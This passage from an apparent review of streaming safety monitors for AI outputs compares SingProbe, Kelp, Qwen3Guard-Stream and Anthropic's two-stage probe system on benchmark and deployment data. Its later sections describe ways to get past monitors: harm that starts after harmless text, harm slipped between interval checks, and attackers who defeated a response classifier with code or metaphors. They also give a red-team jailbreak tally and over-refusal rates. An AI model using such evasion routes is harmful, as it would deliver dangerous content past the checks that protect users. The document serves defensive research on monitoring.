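| Alibaba's Kelp, reproduced | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.951 |
| SingProbe | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

The monitors perform almost equally well on FineHarm. They differ clearly only when safe text comes before the harm, where both versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream do much worse. Softmax weighting with Anthropic's method raises the AUC on the full set from 0.904 to 0.934. SingProbe's gradual switch to softmax weights makes little further difference, with a score slightly higher than that of Anthropic's method on the core set and slightly lower on the full set.

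Of these monitors, Kelp has the highest AUC for classifying whole responses as safe or unsafe (0.994 on the core set), but one of the lower AUCs for classifying individual tokens. A monitor can therefore be very good at recognising harmful responses but poor at finding where the harm starts.

The team that built SingProbe also built the benchmark, and some of its features may make the attacks easier to detect than real ones. Tier 3 joins one model's opening to another model's harmful answer, so a monitor might react to the change in style. The safe continuations in tier 2 reduce this problem, since they also join text from different sources. In these tests, the base model also reads text it didn't write.

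AUC measures how well a monitor ranks tokens, not its false alarm rate or delay, which both depend on the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. The results therefore can't show how many tokens of a harmful response a user would see before each monitor stopped it.

The team measured false alarms separately, on five sets of mathematics, programming and general questions. SingProbe flagged 0.01% of responses on Ling-3.0-flash, the same rate as the reproduced versions of Anthropic's method and Kelp. The strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B flagged 0.06%. But these questions contain little that resembles harmful content. The over-refusal rate with Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B was 11.4% on the sensitive prompts used to test FreoStream, although some of those refusals may have come from GPT-4o itself. A very low false alarm rate on the five sets is therefore poor evidence of how often a method would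 wrongly flag answers about security or medicine.

### Predicting a turn before it happens

A monitor's score may rise before any harmful text appears. The SingProbe team took 500 partial responses that were still safe, recorded SingProbe's score at the last token, and generated eight continuations of each. The share of continuations that became unsafe was about 2% for the partial responses with the lowest scores, 43% for those with the highest, and 12% overall.

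This could partly be a reaction to the request, which the model can still attend to. It can't be a reaction to harmful text, because there wasn't any yet. A reaction to the request might be useful against an attack that hides its instruction in the prompt, because the monitor could take the instruction into account before the model acts on it.

In a second experiment, the team generated many short continuations from 16 safe openings and discarded the half with the highest scores. The share of later text that turned unsafe fell from about 76% to 53%. A system could use this method to steer a response away from harm without stopping it, but it would have to write several versions.

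Predicting that a response will turn harmful conflicts with the aim of SingStreamBench, where a high score on a safe token counts as an error. The usefulness of early warnings depends on what the system does with them. Blocking a response because it might turn harmful could stop many harmless answers, while running a more careful check would usually only delay the response.

### Deciding from the first part of a response

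*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues' monitor reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of at least 0.95 after processing about 18% of a response on average. The monitor may owe much of its speed to the data, so this result may not mean that a monitor could ignore most of a response.

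As noted earlier, most harmful responses in FineHarm probably contain a harmful sentence among their first three. The first 18% of an average one is nearly four sentences, so a monitor that reaches a verdict at that point has probably seen harmful text. In a 400-token response whose harmful content starts at token 301, the first 18% is 72 harmless tokens. A monitor that reaches a verdict there can be right only by reacting to the request, predicting that the response will turn harmful, or guessing.

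Mishra and colleagues found a similar early signal in a much larger dataset. Seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, answered about 6,000 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled 3.66% of the 41,944 responses harmful. The researchers then fine-tuned five guards on full responses and tested them on partial ones. With 30% of the text, the guards generally reached 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC, a detection measure suited to rare events.

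The prompts were ordinary questions, direct harmful requests and prompt injections, so a model's first words often show whether it is refusing or complying. In the two-phase example, the first 30 percent of the response is 120 tokens, all harmless. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could begin with harmless text or delay the harm until after a check.

In their results, the best guard, a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B, had a recall of 87.6% and a precision of 74.9% when it saw the full response. On the test set of 6,998 responses, that works out to about 218 harmful responses caught, 31 missed and 73 safe ones flagged. The guard flagged only about 1.1% of safe responses, but a quarter of its alarms were false because harmful responses were so rare.

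Blocking on the prompt alone would be worse, because for all five guards, more than half of the blocked responses would have been safe. The study supports waiting to see at least some of the response. However, it tested the guards at fixed points and didn't run a complete monitor that stops responses, so it didn't measure how much harmful text users would see or how many safe answers repeated checks would interrupt.

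### How often to check

When a system checks a response only at intervals, harmful text can reach the user between checks. Suppose it checks every 100 tokens, and the harmful content begins just after the check at token 300. If the check at token 400 runs before the system releases that token, 99 harmful tokens have already reached the user. If harmful content is equally likely to begin at any position between two checks, the average is about 50 tokens.

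Checking every token would remove this delay if the monitor were perfect. But suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe response, and the checks are independent. The share of safe responses stopped after n checks is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Checks in a 1,000-token response | Most harmful tokens released before a check | Safe responses wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (every 100 tokens) | 99 | 1.0% |
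| 40 (every 25 tokens) | 24 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 (every token) | 0 | 63% |

To keep the last figure at 1%, the false alarm rate per check would have to be about 0.001%.

Real checks aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar contexts and usually get similar scores. The share of responses wrongly stopped should therefore be well below 63%. But it will still tend to grow with response length, so developers should report false alarms per response, especially for long responses.

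Averaging the scores over several tokens reduces false alarms but adds some delay. For example, a monitor might average the raw scores over a window of 16 tokens and raise an alarm whenever the average is above 0. If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the monitor raises no alarm. But if harmless tokens score −3 and harmful ones score 3, the window must contain nine harmful tokens before the average rises above 0. After training, Anthropic's monitor uses a running average instead of a fixed window, which has the same tradeoff.

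A system can also hold text back until a check has cleared it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back 100 tokens delays the answer by two seconds. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back only the text before the first check. That protects against harmful text early in the response, but to stop harmful text at token 301, the system would have to keep holding text back throughout the response.

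The extra computation depends on the type of check. Any-Depth Alignment's lookahead version could add up to 20 tokens for every 100 the model writes. Its probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the response is, while the separate guard models it was compared with took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token response. SingProbe checks every token and adds less than 0.5% to the time between tokens.

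### Monitors in commercial use

Anthropic's monitor combines frequent checks that use little compute with a second check that uses more. Its earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for responses, and attackers got past the response classifier by having the model write in code or metaphors. The newer classifiers evaluate the response together with the prompt. This should also help with two-phase outputs, because the instruction that causes the turn to harmful content may be easier to recognise than the first few harmful words.

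In the newer system, a linear probe reads Claude's hidden states throughout the response. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it isn't meant to catch two-phase outputs on other subjects.

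Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system's decisions don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the traffic it received. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the 0.05% isn't a false alarm rate.

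People hired to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Testing of the earlier system found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four, so finding only one is encouraging but could be luck.

To count as a successful jailbreak, an answer had to contain at least half as much detail as one from an unprotected model, so a short harmful passage written before the system stopped the response wouldn't have counted. A separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges treats an attack as blocked if the classifier raises an alarm at any point, even after most of the harmful text has been written. Cunningham and colleagues note that this may underestimate the attack success rate. The timing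 of the alarm could make a large difference when the harmful content starts late in a response.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the company's documents from 2025. A light filter picks out high-risk topics, and a classifier that needs more compute runs only on those. This setup could miss a response that stays on an ordinary topic until late, unless the filter keeps running as the model writes.

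These accounts describe systems from 2025 and January 1, 2026, so they can't show what protects the companies' newest models in late 2026. They also don't report results by where in the response the harmful content begins, which users of those models would need to judge the protection against outputs that start harmless and turn harmful.
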